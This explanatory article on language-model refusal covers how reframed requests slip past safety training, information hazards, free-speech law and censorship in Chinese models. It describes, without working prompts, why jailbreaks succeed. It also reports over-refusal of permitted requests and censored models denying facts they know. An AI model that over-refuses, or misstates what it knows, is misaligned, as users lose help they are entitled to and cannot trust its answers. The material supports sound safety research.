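# Truthful but harmful answers from language models: how the framing of a request affects refusal

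## What a reframed request is and why refusals can miss it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to hold conversations, follow instructions and decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. But a model may decline a plainly worded question and then give the same information when the user gives the question a different purpose or setting.

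### How a chat model comes to refuse

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model's internal numbers (its weights) are adjusted over an enormous amount of text so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a fairly small open model pre-trained on 25 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, Wikipedia and other material. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and hardly ever refuses.

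Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. NVIDIA used more than 18 million samples for this stage, most of them unrelated to safety. Others paired an unsafe prompt with a suitable refusal, and for prompts about self-harm the example reply encouraged the user to contact a helpline. NVIDIA balanced the unsafe prompts with safe ones.

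The arithmetic behind this is the same for a refusal as for any other reply. For a prompt x and an example reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, fine-tuning lowers the quantity

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after everything before it. Suppose x is a harmful request and y is "I can't assist with that", one of twenty stock refusals that *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) lists as training targets. Lowering the loss makes those words likelier after x, and also after prompts that look to the model like x. The formula has no term for harm. Whatever the model learns about harm, it has to pick up from the choice of examples.

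A model does not need many examples of refusals to learn to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples, and the model then replied safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used a larger share in *How I Aligned Your Model*, giving 10.5% of the training signal to harmful prompts with refusals. Another 16% went to harmless prompts with answers, and many of these prompts were worded like the harmful ones. The rest went to general instructions. They had to add short harmless requests because nearly every short task request in the safety data otherwise came with a refusal, and a model could have learned to refuse short requests.

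Many developers then train the model on comparisons between replies. Neuwinger and colleagues sampled several replies from their fine-tuned model and, in each pair, marked a refusal as better than an unsafe answer if the prompt was harmful, and a helpful answer as better than a refusal if it was harmless. The training method matters as well as the data. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models by supervised fine-tuning, by fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and by preference comparisons, and found that the method changed how the models computed a refusal internally.

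### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training changes a model's answers more than its stored knowledge. The most direct evidence comes from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which examined where models store facts. Du and colleagues ran a model on a true statement (Paris is in France) and a false one (Seattle is in France), then copied the internal activity at one location from the true run into the false run. If the model's output moved towards "true", that location held part of the fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting maps before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The internal pattern that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and that drives refusal, did change. These were simple facts in small models, and the study also found that post-training adds some new representations of knowledge.

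Test scores support this, with one exception. In Neuwinger and colleagues' comparison of Apertus before and after its developers' instruction tuning, a measure of toxic output fell from 45.9 to 4.7 and over-refusal on one benchmark rose from 2.1% to 82.6%, while the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose only from 60.1 to 61.6. Qwen3.5's scores changed in much the same way. Llama-3.1's knowledge score, however, rose from 45.1 to 72.0. Perhaps the base model had the knowledge but handled the test format badly, though the scores alone are not enough to tell.

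A stronger version of the claim, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that post-training only brings it out. Critics answer that on many tasks a little post-training is not enough to reach the best performance. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the dispute by measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the model's help. Pre-training made good scores reachable, though sometimes only with programs gigabytes long, and post-training shortened the programs by several orders of magnitude. These results suggest that both sides are partly right, since the ability is present after pre-training but post-training makes it much easier to access. The tasks were mathematics, translation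 and instruction following, so the findings apply to refusal only by analogy.

A model that refuses a question usually still has the answer, and the evidence for this is more direct when the knowledge is dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards in open models, which suggests that the safeguards had not erased the knowledge. To get models that lacked it, the researchers had to filter documents on dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful uses) out of the pre-training text.

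### The arithmetic ban

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a school wants its pupils to do their own sums, so it tells a chat model never to discuss arithmetic. The developer also trains the model on examples in which it declines to add or multiply. When a pupil asks for three plus two, the model declines. But when the pupil then asks "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", a question Vergara-Browne and colleagues use as an example of school mathematics, the model answers five.

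| Part of the request | The sum | The word problem |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent subject | Arithmetic | Fruit |
| Form | Numbers and "plus" | An everyday question |
| Calculation needed | 3 + 2 | 3 + 2 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 5 |
| Model's reply | Declines | Answers |

A direct request states plainly what information the person wants. An indirect request seeks the same information under another description, purpose or setting, much as a word problem can pose the same calculation as a sum. Framing is everything in a request except the information sought, including the stated purpose, the role that the user or model is to play, the format and the tone. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) coded requests on nine features, including whether the user gives a motive and whether the user presents the act as common practice.

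A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to give what the user asked for. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used nearly the same test, asking human raters whether the response provided the information. Tone is a poor guide to whether a reply is a refusal. Under the grading instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a reply counts as a refusal if it withholds the harmful content, even if it offers other help, and as compliance if it supplies the content after voicing concern.

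A request can also be blocked without any decision by the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the model's own written refusal from a classifier that stops the request and a filter that checks the finished output. On one set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The combined figure would be a poor measure of the model's caution, because most of it came from the classifier.

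Over-refusal is refusing a request that the model could have answered safely. A stock example, repeated in *AOR-Bench* (2026), is refusing to tell a programmer how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Under the arithmetic ban, the equivalent would be refusing to explain how to add a contact to a phone. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such errors to harmless wording in the harmful training examples, which the model comes to associate with refusing. It supports this explanation with a remedy in which 248 harmless examples built around that wording gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than about 22,000 generic ones. Over-refusal is also widespread. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal rate across 32 leading systems, meaning that systems that refused more harmful requests also tended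 to refuse more safe ones.

A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to give an answer that its safety training was meant to prevent. The pupil's fruit question is a simple example. Most indirect requests are not jailbreaks, because most people who ask about three apples and two oranges want to know about fruit.

Researchers also need an output judge, a person or model that reads each reply and scores it for harm, refusal or quality. Searching for phrases like "I can't" is easier, but *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) rejects this method because it undercounts refusals by an amount that varies with a model's style. Model judges also have limits. The instructions for the judge in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) state that the prompt is harmless, and the judge checks only for an unwarranted denial.

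### Two explanations from 2023

The best-known account of why refusals fail is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). It treats a jailbreak as a pair of prompts, an original prompt P that the model is trained to refuse and a modified prompt P′ that is meant to get an on-topic response to P. *Jailbroken* proposes two reasons why safety training could fail to stop P′ from working.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In the arithmetic case, the model has learned to help with everyday questions and to avoid sums. The fruit question is both an everyday question and a sum, so the model may answer it instead of refusing.

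Their other explanation was mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand inputs it was never trained to refuse. If every example used to teach the arithmetic ban contained digits and a plus sign, the training didn't cover the fruit question.

The two explanations suggest different fixes. If the problem is coverage, adding word problems to the refusal examples should help. If the goals compete, the developer can put more weight on the ban, but the model will then probably refuse ordinary questions about fruit more often.

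Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time, with 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to the unmodified prompts 3% of the time, and Claude never did. For each prompt, at least one of the modifications worked on each model. They also argued that larger models would not fix this, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input, so safety training has more to cover. They had no access to the training data or the insides of either model, and said they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

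Those models have since been replaced, but researchers still use the explanations, and Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) start from them. Newer results fit the coverage explanation fairly well. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to none of 200 harmful prompts in English but to 13.7% of their translated variants. They also trained another model, Apertus-8B, on safety examples in 44 languages. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in those languages and from 11.0% to 2.3% in 16 languages left out of the training. Safety training can evidently extend beyond its examples when they are varied enough. But translation does not always weaken refusals, since Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English than in translation.

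The same experiments show a drawback that looks more like competing goals. When Neuwinger and colleagues placed harmful requests inside known jailbreak framings, Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers less than 0.1% of the time, but it also refused 31.1% of harmless requests in such framings. Mislabelled requests may account for part of that figure, since expert raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Still, a model that refuses whenever it sees a suspicious framing has learned to detect the framing rather than the harm its developers wanted it to detect.

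### A decision about the request, a harm in the answer

Both explanations concern how a model sorts requests, but even a model that sorted them very well would face a more basic difficulty. The model decides whether to refuse based on the request, while the harm depends on the answer and on what someone does with it. In the school example, the answer "five" spoils a pupil's homework whether the question was about a sum or about fruit, but it does no harm if the reader is a greengrocer.

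In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) say that refusal training treats each prompt as either safe, in which case the model should comply fully, or unsafe, in which case it should decline. The model then relies on the intent that the wording suggests. They show two prompts that ask for exactly the same technical information, one of them worded a little more like a plan to do harm. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral version in full and refused the other. This single example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that wording can change the model's decision even when the information requested is the same. At least one of the two replies must have been a mistake, and which one depends on the content of the answer. A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and still help, because recognising harm and refusing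 are separate steps.

Judging the answer instead is difficult. When Neuwinger and colleagues had a second model re-score 5,000 replies, it agreed closely with their main judge on whether the model had refused a harmless request (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On whether a reply to a harmful request was unsafe, kappa was only 0.46, mostly because the main judge was stricter about partial answers and information with legitimate uses. Wei and colleagues had avoided this difficulty by counting any on-topic response as a failure of the safeguard, without scoring its accuracy. Their method doesn't settle how to classify an on-topic answer that is wrong, or one that the user asked to be wrong. In *Large Language Models Are Involuntary Truth-Tellers*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2024) found that models would treat a harmful request as harmless because it asked for a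 false answer, and then give a true one.

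## Truth and harm as separate properties of an answer

Truth and harm are separate properties, and an answer can have either one without the other. A model that answers a harmful request because it asks for something untrue is wrongly treating falsehood as a sign of safety.

An answer is true if what it states matches the facts. Long answers are often partly true, so it helps to check each claim separately. An answer is harmful if giving it makes it more likely that someone gets hurt, physically, financially or otherwise, than if no answer had been given. One can judge whether an answer is true from the answer and the facts, but judging whether it is harmful also requires knowing who is reading it, what they want and what they could have found out anyway.

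### Four kinds of answer

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| True | Telling a greengrocer that three plus two is five | Telling a burglar when a family will be back from holiday |
| False | A character in a children's story insisting that three plus two is six | A field guide listing a poisonous mushroom as safe to eat |

The burglar is an example that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives in *Information Hazards* (2011). The field guide was a real book. In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts cooked what *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had identified as edible, and both needed liver transplants, as Tone (2026) recounts in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*

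Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who receives it. A family's return date could help a burglar, but the neighbour who feeds the cat needs to know it. If the facts change, the same answer can become false without becoming safe. A burglar with the wrong date may miss his chance, or he may break in while the family is at home, which could be much worse.

### Information hazards

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. He leaves out false information, partly because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. The term therefore covers only answers that are both true and harmful.

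He also sorts these hazards by the form that the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. For a baker with a secret bread recipe, the equivalent would be the recipe leaking. An idea hazard needs only the general idea. A rival who hears that the bread contains mashed potato can probably work out the quantities. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough to create a hazard.

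An attention hazard arises when somebody points to information that is already public. If a baker's recipe is one of four hundred in an old cookbook, a rival gains a lot from learning which page to open. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, such as a bad role model. Bostrom notes that firms can similarly copy each other's processes. The rival might learn more from watching the baker work for a morning than from reading the recipe.

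Attempts to hide information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A model's refusal could in principle have the same effect by suggesting that there is something worth finding. But a stock refusal to a plainly dangerous question probably reveals very little.

### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

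People who study false news use different terms. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines misinformation as false information shared without intent to harm, and disinformation as false information knowingly shared to cause harm. Malinformation is genuine information shared to cause harm, often by making private material public.

These definitions concern what the sharer intended, whereas the four-way table concerns what the answer does, so the two match less closely than they seem to. The mushroom guide counts as misinformation because nobody meant any harm, yet two people nearly died. A newspaper that names a witness to a crime only to inform its readers creates an information hazard without spreading malinformation. For a chat model, effect is the better criterion, because the model usually has to infer the intentions of the person asking.

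The term "malinformation" is also contested. Critics, including some journalists, say it lets people treat true but inconvenient statements as a kind of pollution. The objection has some force, because once true statements can be called harmful, much depends on who decides what counts as harm.

### The argument from falsehood to harmlessness

Written out as an argument, the reasoning that lets a request for a false answer through would go like this:

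1. The request asks for a false answer.
2. If a request asks for a false answer, the answer will be false.
3. A false answer contains no truth that anyone could use.
4. An answer can do harm only by giving someone truth that they can use.
5. So the answer to this request cannot do harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but a model need not reason through these steps. It may instead have learned in training that people who ask for false things mostly want stories, jokes and quiz questions.

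The request usually does ask for a false answer, at least in its wording. A teacher who asks for a wrong answer to 17 × 24 for a multiple-choice test wants a wrong answer, but someone else could type the same words hoping for the right one.

A model asked for a false answer may still give a true one. If a teacher asks for a wrong answer to a multiplication problem and the model writes 408, the correct product, the answer is true despite the request. Zhou and colleagues found that models make the same mistake with harmful requests, giving true answers when asked for false ones.

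Courts in libel cases have long had to decide what a label can do. A newspaper that falsely accuses a man of a crime can't escape a lawsuit by adding that the report may be inaccurate, as the law professor Eugene Volokh explains in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024). Calling the piece fiction or parody may well protect the newspaper, because the piece then asserts no facts about the man. This works because a libel damages his reputation only if readers believe it. But a correct multiplication is still correct in a novel, and a reader who suspects that it is correct can check it. A label of "fiction" or "false" therefore removes much less of the harm when the harm comes from using the information.

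An answer that is false as a whole can still contain usable truth. For example, if each of the ten telephone numbers on a list independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The list as a whole is therefore false about 65% of the time, but on average nine of its ten numbers are right, so it is nearly as good as a perfect list for anyone who wants to call people.

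A single ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit is also 90% correct, but calling it will reach a stranger or nobody. The usefulness of a partly correct answer depends on whether its parts work separately, like the entries in the list, or only together, like the digits. Even the wrong number has some use, because someone who knows that exactly one digit is wrong has 90 numbers left to try (ten positions, nine other digits for each), compared with ten billion for someone starting from nothing.

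A wholly false answer can also be informative if the reader knows that it is false. For example, a reader who is told that 91 is prime, and knows that this answer is false, learns that 91 is not prime. If there are k equally likely answers, ruling one out provides log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits of information. This is 1 bit when k is 2 but only about 0.15 bits when k is 10, so readers learn much less from a false answer to an open-ended question.

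Bostrom's categories add another way for the premise to fail. If the rival baker gets a recipe with every quantity wrong, the data are useless, but the rival still learns about the mashed potato.

The last premise, that only usable truth can do harm, is wrong. Bostrom mentions a carcinogenic drug that people believe to be safe. Volokh describes an AI-written summary that contains a damaging falsehood about a person whom the reader was thinking of hiring, and notes that a single reader is enough for libel. A narrower premise, that false information can't help a person carry out a harmful plan, is more plausible, and is perhaps what a developer has in mind when worrying about dangerous instructions. But it still applies only if the answer is false and contains no usable truth. Bad instructions can also be dangerous in themselves, as a wrong guide to repairing car brakes would be.

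The much weaker claim that requests for false answers are less often harmful than other requests is probably true, and a model could reasonably learn this pattern. The pattern becomes unreliable once people have a reason to choose their wording for its effect on the model.

### Hard cases for the definition of harm

The definition of harm used so far compares giving an answer with giving none. Some kinds of fact put this definition under strain.

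A true answer can do harm even when it repeats public facts, and the harm depends on how much effort the answer saves, which may be a few seconds or several months. *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a 2005 article by Volokh, describes how a manual for contract killers became easier to get after a court case took it off the market, because opponents of censorship posted copies online. Volokh concludes that the internet has greatly reduced the benefits of banning such material, though not to zero. Bostrom's attention hazard explains part of the remaining benefit. Someone who wants to do damage has to search through a huge number of public facts, and an answer that picks out the right ones saves them that work.

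Dual-use facts are harder to handle because, as Volokh points out, the distributor often cannot know how each reader will use them, so a ban stops the good uses along with the bad. Articles about security flaws, for example, help people repair their systems but also help intruders.

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. Let q be the share of people asking who would misuse the answer, u the amount by which the answer raises their chance of success, H the damage if they succeed, and b the benefit to each of the other people. Then, for each answer given,

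expected harm = q × u × H

expected benefit = (1 − q) × b

Suppose people ask which bicycle locks are easy to cut. One in a thousand is a thief, the answer raises the thief's chance of success by ten percentage points, and a bicycle costs 500 euros. The expected harm is 0.001 × 0.1 × 500 euros, or five cents per answer. If honest cyclists gain more than about five cents each from buying a better lock, the answer does more good than harm. These numbers are invented, and the real share of thieves and the real effect of the answer are very hard to estimate. But the example shows a flaw in defining an answer as harmful whenever its expected harm is above zero. Nearly every useful fact would then count as slightly harmful, because somebody could misuse it. In practice, "harmful" has to mean that the expected harm is large compared with the benefit.

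Other facts are harmless one at a time but harmful together. A family's address, the dates of their holiday and the place where they keep the spare key are each of little use to a burglar, but with all three he could enter the house while they are away. Bostrom makes the same observation about research, where dangerous technologies draw on many fields, most of them respectable. In the formula, u depends on what the person already knows. A model that considers each question separately could give the burglar all three facts without any one answer looking harmful. Yet if it refused to give any fact that could contribute to harm in combination with others, it could answer hardly any questions.

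### True facts that a government wants withheld

The most awkward case is a true statement that a model withholds for political reasons. China's 2023 interim rules for generative AI forbid content that harms "the nation's image" or undermines "national unity and social stability". Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe these rules and compare four Chinese models with five others on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each model every question 100 times.

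When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused from 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan) of them, and DeepSeek refused about 36%. The other models refused less than 3%. Some replies were worse than refusals, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The two groups differed less in how often their answers were completely inaccurate, at about 8% to 22% for the Chinese models and 6% to 10% for the rest.

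Pan and Xu say that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the difference, but two of their checks make that explanation more likely. The gap in refusals shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics, which would not be expected if the Chinese models were just more cautious or less capable. Switching from Chinese to English also changed the refusal rates less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one, so the language of the training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may still be part of it. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

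A wrong answer might mean only that the model doesn't know the right one. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, examined this possibility in two models from the Chinese Qwen3 family. They generated 960 questions on sensitive topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, took the 100 that one of the models answered least accurately, and kept 90 for the test. They compiled more than 1,500 facts to serve as correct answers from replies by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model. They dropped any fact that appeared in fewer than three of its twenty replies to a question, and had a second model verify the rest. A judge model then marked whether each Qwen3 reply stated a fact, contradicted it or left it out.

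The models often denied things that they could state correctly on another attempt. Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten replies to each question and counted a fact only if the replies stated it more often than they contradicted it. By this measure, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts at first and 73% after further training on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. That training contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have had them already. Both models were also almost as accurate as an uncensored model at judging whether their own earlier replies were false. No method removed all the falsehoods.

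The 26% also counts against the premise that false answers contain no usable truth. The researchers picked these questions because the answers were so bad, yet a patient reader could still have collected about a quarter of the facts. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how these models answer ordinary questions on Chinese politics. Another limitation is that one language model produced the list of correct facts and a second checked it, with no historian involved.

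The dispute in this case is about harm. Under the Chinese rules, an accurate account of a massacre may count as harmful because it damages the country's image or disturbs public order. To most people outside the Chinese government, withholding the account is harmful because it leaves citizens misinformed about their own history. Bostrom allows for differences of viewpoint, noting that it is a hazard for a wanted criminal if the police learn where he is, although it can be a good thing that they do. Counting only harm to people, and not to a state's reputation, would exclude part of what the Chinese rules cover. It would not settle the dispute, because a government can always predict that a true statement will cause unrest in which people get hurt. Such a prediction needs evidence, and it should need more when the facts embarrass the government making it.

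A refusal rate alone can't show that a model is safe. A model trained to withhold weapon designs and one trained to withhold history may both score well on a list of forbidden questions, because the score depends on which questions the list's author chose to forbid.

### The case for openness

In his paper, Bostrom catalogues ways that truth can cause harm, but he begins by acknowledging a widespread presumption in favour of knowledge, which he takes seriously. He writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harms and ignorance has dangers of its own. When the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, the remedy may be to supply the rest. Secrecy policies have also tended to serve the people who run them. He suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness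 is itself an information hazard, namely that norms of truth-telling are fragile and each convenient exception weakens them. Bostrom does not decide between this view and a more selective one.

American lawyers have had to be more definite, because the First Amendment protects speech and much true speech is useful to criminals. Volokh's 2005 article defines crime-facilitating speech as any communication that, intentionally or not, conveys information that makes it easier or safer for someone to commit a crime or a similar wrong, or to get away with it. This includes manuals for murderers, but also computer science papers on security flaws, newspaper reports that name witnesses, and drivers who flash their lights to warn others of a speed trap. Volokh mainly argues that a rule for one of these will affect the others. If a court let the state punish everyone who knowingly publishes something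 useful to criminals, the state could punish the publishers of many newspapers and textbooks as well as the publisher of a murder manual.

Volokh would protect such speech with three exceptions. The first is speech to a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use it for a crime. The second is information with virtually no lawful use, such as other people's passwords. The third is information that could lead to extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has good uses. Volokh is quite confident about the first exception and more tentative about the other two.

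Volokh's article contains no formula, but its exceptions match the terms of the formula above fairly well. For a known criminal, q is close to one; for a stolen password, b is close to zero; and for a plague, H is so large that even tiny values of q and u are too much. Outside these extremes, Volokh prefers not to restrict speech, partly because courts would estimate the values badly and partly because narrow restrictions tend to grow.

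Early replies were friendly. CITP's *Recommended Reading*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, was persuaded that many free-speech cases share this structure. The law professor Steven Gey largely agreed with Volokh's conclusions but warned that the amount of protection would depend on how narrowly courts read the exceptions for extraordinary harm and for speech with no lawful use. Volokh (2005), in *Does My Academic's Heart Good*, quotes this reply and cheerfully accepts it. Gey's warning still raises a serious difficulty, because "extraordinarily serious" has no natural boundary. An essay excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, urges federal courts to apply the harm principle to every speech crime, not only to incitement and threats.

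A federal appeals court has since split 2-1 over the exception for known criminals. In *U.S. v. Arthur*, it upheld a law against teaching a person to make explosives while knowing that the person intends a violent federal crime. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025) reproduces much of the reasoning. The majority reasoned that such teaching is no different from handing over the explosives, because the other person could not commit the crime without it. It also noted that the law would not apply to someone who taught a wide audience and only later learned that one member was dangerous.

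Judge Roger Gregory dissented. He argued that prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that a speaker deliberately avoided finding out, so a professor lecturing on combustion might be at risk if someone in the audience had seemed threatening, and careful speakers would keep quiet. Gregory added that the information was already public, so a ban on repeating it burdens the speaker without keeping it from the listener. In January 2026 the same court overturned the convictions of Ali Al-Timimi. It found his speeches deeply offensive, but he had neither urged a concrete criminal plan nor given operational help with any particular crime.

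Over-refusal in a model is much like the silence that Gregory feared from careful speakers. Tone, who writes for the free-speech organisation FIRE, expects AI companies to make their chatbots over-refuse if courts hold them liable for the results of their chatbots' advice. Companies cannot review every answer in advance, so they would block whole subjects, starting with practical advice. Tone accepts that a chatbot that coaches someone through robbing a specific bank is in a different position from a book. Courts have not yet settled whether the First Amendment covers the output of language models at all. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call such output speech, and that the case then settled. Volokh argues in a 2024 essay that the First Amendment probably does cover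 it, mainly because readers have a right to receive information whoever or whatever produced it.

These arguments limit what a government may punish, but they don't determine what a developer's model should answer. Volokh's 2005 article explicitly leaves aside the ethical question of when speakers should hold back from saying what the law allows. The presumption in favour of openness still applies to that question, so a developer should have a better reason than discomfort for withholding true information.

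The exception for known criminals is harder to apply to chat models. A textbook author writes for thousands of strangers, while the accomplice in a robbery knows his partner. A chat model answers one person at a time, like the accomplice, but its only information about that person comes from the conversation, and a user with bad intentions may not mention them.

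## When an answer is labelled false but is true, and the reverse

When people ask language models for a false answer, the models often give a true one instead, which makes these requests less safe to grant. Researchers have also found that models sometimes do the opposite and present a useless answer as a real one.

### Why deliberate error is hard

Someone who wants to give a wrong answer to 1/2 + 1/3 has to know that the right answer is 5/6 to be sure of avoiding it. An honest answer requires only that knowledge. To fool anyone, a wrong answer also has to look like a mistake a person could make, and the working has to lead to it. An answer of 2/5 would do, because pupils often add the tops and the bottoms separately, but 900 would not.

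In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, could give wrong answers on request. They took 100 questions from each of four tests: GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), MATH (competition problems at five levels of difficulty), HotPotQA (general-knowledge questions that combine several facts) and ProofWriter (deductions from a list of facts and rules). They asked the model each question twice, once for a correct solution and once for a deliberately wrong one with an explanation of the error. On all four tests, the model was about as accurate when asked for a wrong solution as when asked for a correct one, although following the instruction to be wrong should have made its accuracy collapse.

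For 1/2 + 1/3, the supposedly wrong solution converted the fractions to 3/6 and 2/6 and added them to get 5/6, which is correct. The model then wrote that the addition was the mistake and that the sum should have been "5/6, not 5/6". Another question was about the nationality of the author of *Fifty Shades Freed*. The "wrong" solution gave the right nationality (English), and the model then objected to one of its own steps without any evidence.

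Zhou and colleagues concluded that language models are unable to reason falsely on purpose, which is stronger than their experiment supports. They tested one model and scored its final answers, but bad reasoning can end in a true answer. For example, crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which happens to be correct. A model that wrote this would have followed the instruction to reason falsely and still scored a point for accuracy. The model's answer to 3/6 + 2/6 is a real failure to reason falsely, since every step in it is right, but the scores alone do not show how many of its other correct answers were. The model may also have been able to make errors but given the usual answer instead, because 3/6 + 2/6 is followed by 5/6 in nearly all the text it learned from.

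This is the weakness that can lead a model to give a true and harmful answer to a request for a false one.

LLaMA-3, one of the models that Zhou and colleagues examined, had a different fault. It tended to refuse any instruction to create false content, even a request for a fallacious proof of a mathematical theorem. This prevents leaks, but it treats false content as if it were harmful. In the four-way table of true, false, harmless and harmful answers, a fallacious proof is false but harmless, like a storybook character's claim that three plus two is six. A lecturer might want one so that students can look for the error. The falsehood of the requested content is a poor reason either to refuse a request or to accept it. Zhou and colleagues advised against refusing all false content, partly because a model would then refuse many harmless requests.

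### Playing a pupil who gets it wrong

The best newer evidence comes from education. Trainee teachers can practise on a language model that plays a child with a particular misunderstanding, and the model has to keep making that child's mistakes. For example, if the child always takes the smaller digit from the larger, the model has to answer 26 for 52 − 38, although it can work out the correct answer, 14.

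Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, found that models were much worse at reproducing a pupil's error than at solving the problem correctly. They used 1,857 school mathematics questions on which teachers had linked wrong answers to the misunderstandings behind them. To improve the models, they generated training examples and checked whether each misunderstanding led back to the pupil's answer. Suppose the question asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, and a pupil answers 17. One model infers that the pupil takes the range to be the largest number. A second model, given only that misunderstanding, then answers the question. If it also gets 17, the explanation probably fits, and the example gets more weight in training. This method modestly improved accuracy at reproducing a given pupil's error, by up to 9%.

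More recent models still depart from the knowledge they are assigned. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) call this problem competence leakage. They studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, but chose only conversations with at least one departure, so their figures do not show how common departures are. Knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had made up 66.9% of the departures in a subtraction lesson, 55.4% in a science lesson and 36.5% in an addition lesson for younger children.

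Xu and colleagues then took moments in the subtraction and science lessons where GPT-5.3-chat had leaked and retested them on five model configurations. Given only the teacher's question, GPT-5.3-chat leaked again in 61.7% of the subtraction trials. When it also had the earlier conversation, it leaked in between 70% and 90%, depending on how the researchers supplied the conversation. In the science lesson, adding the conversation raised the rate from 21.6% to between 33.3% and 47.1%. These rates are high partly because the researchers picked cases where GPT-5.3-chat had already leaked, which also puts it at a disadvantage against the other models. But this selection does not easily explain the difference between a single question and a conversation, because both rates come from the same model. A test that asks one question at a time will probably overstate a model's ability to make deliberate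 errors.

More capable models generally leaked less, but extra reasoning was less useful. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on single questions but more in conversations. Perhaps a model that reasons longer about a teacher's question is more likely to answer it.

A simulated pupil should also change its answer for the reasons a real pupil would. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), seven models played a pupil who had given a wrong answer and then received feedback from a teacher. A real pupil would be most likely to give up the error when the feedback addressed the misunderstanding behind it, but the models gave it up at nearly the same high rate whatever the feedback was. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) traces such failures to a "competence paradox", because developers train models to be capable and to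 correct themselves, while a simulated pupil must not be more capable or better at correcting itself than the pupil it represents.

### Failing a test on purpose

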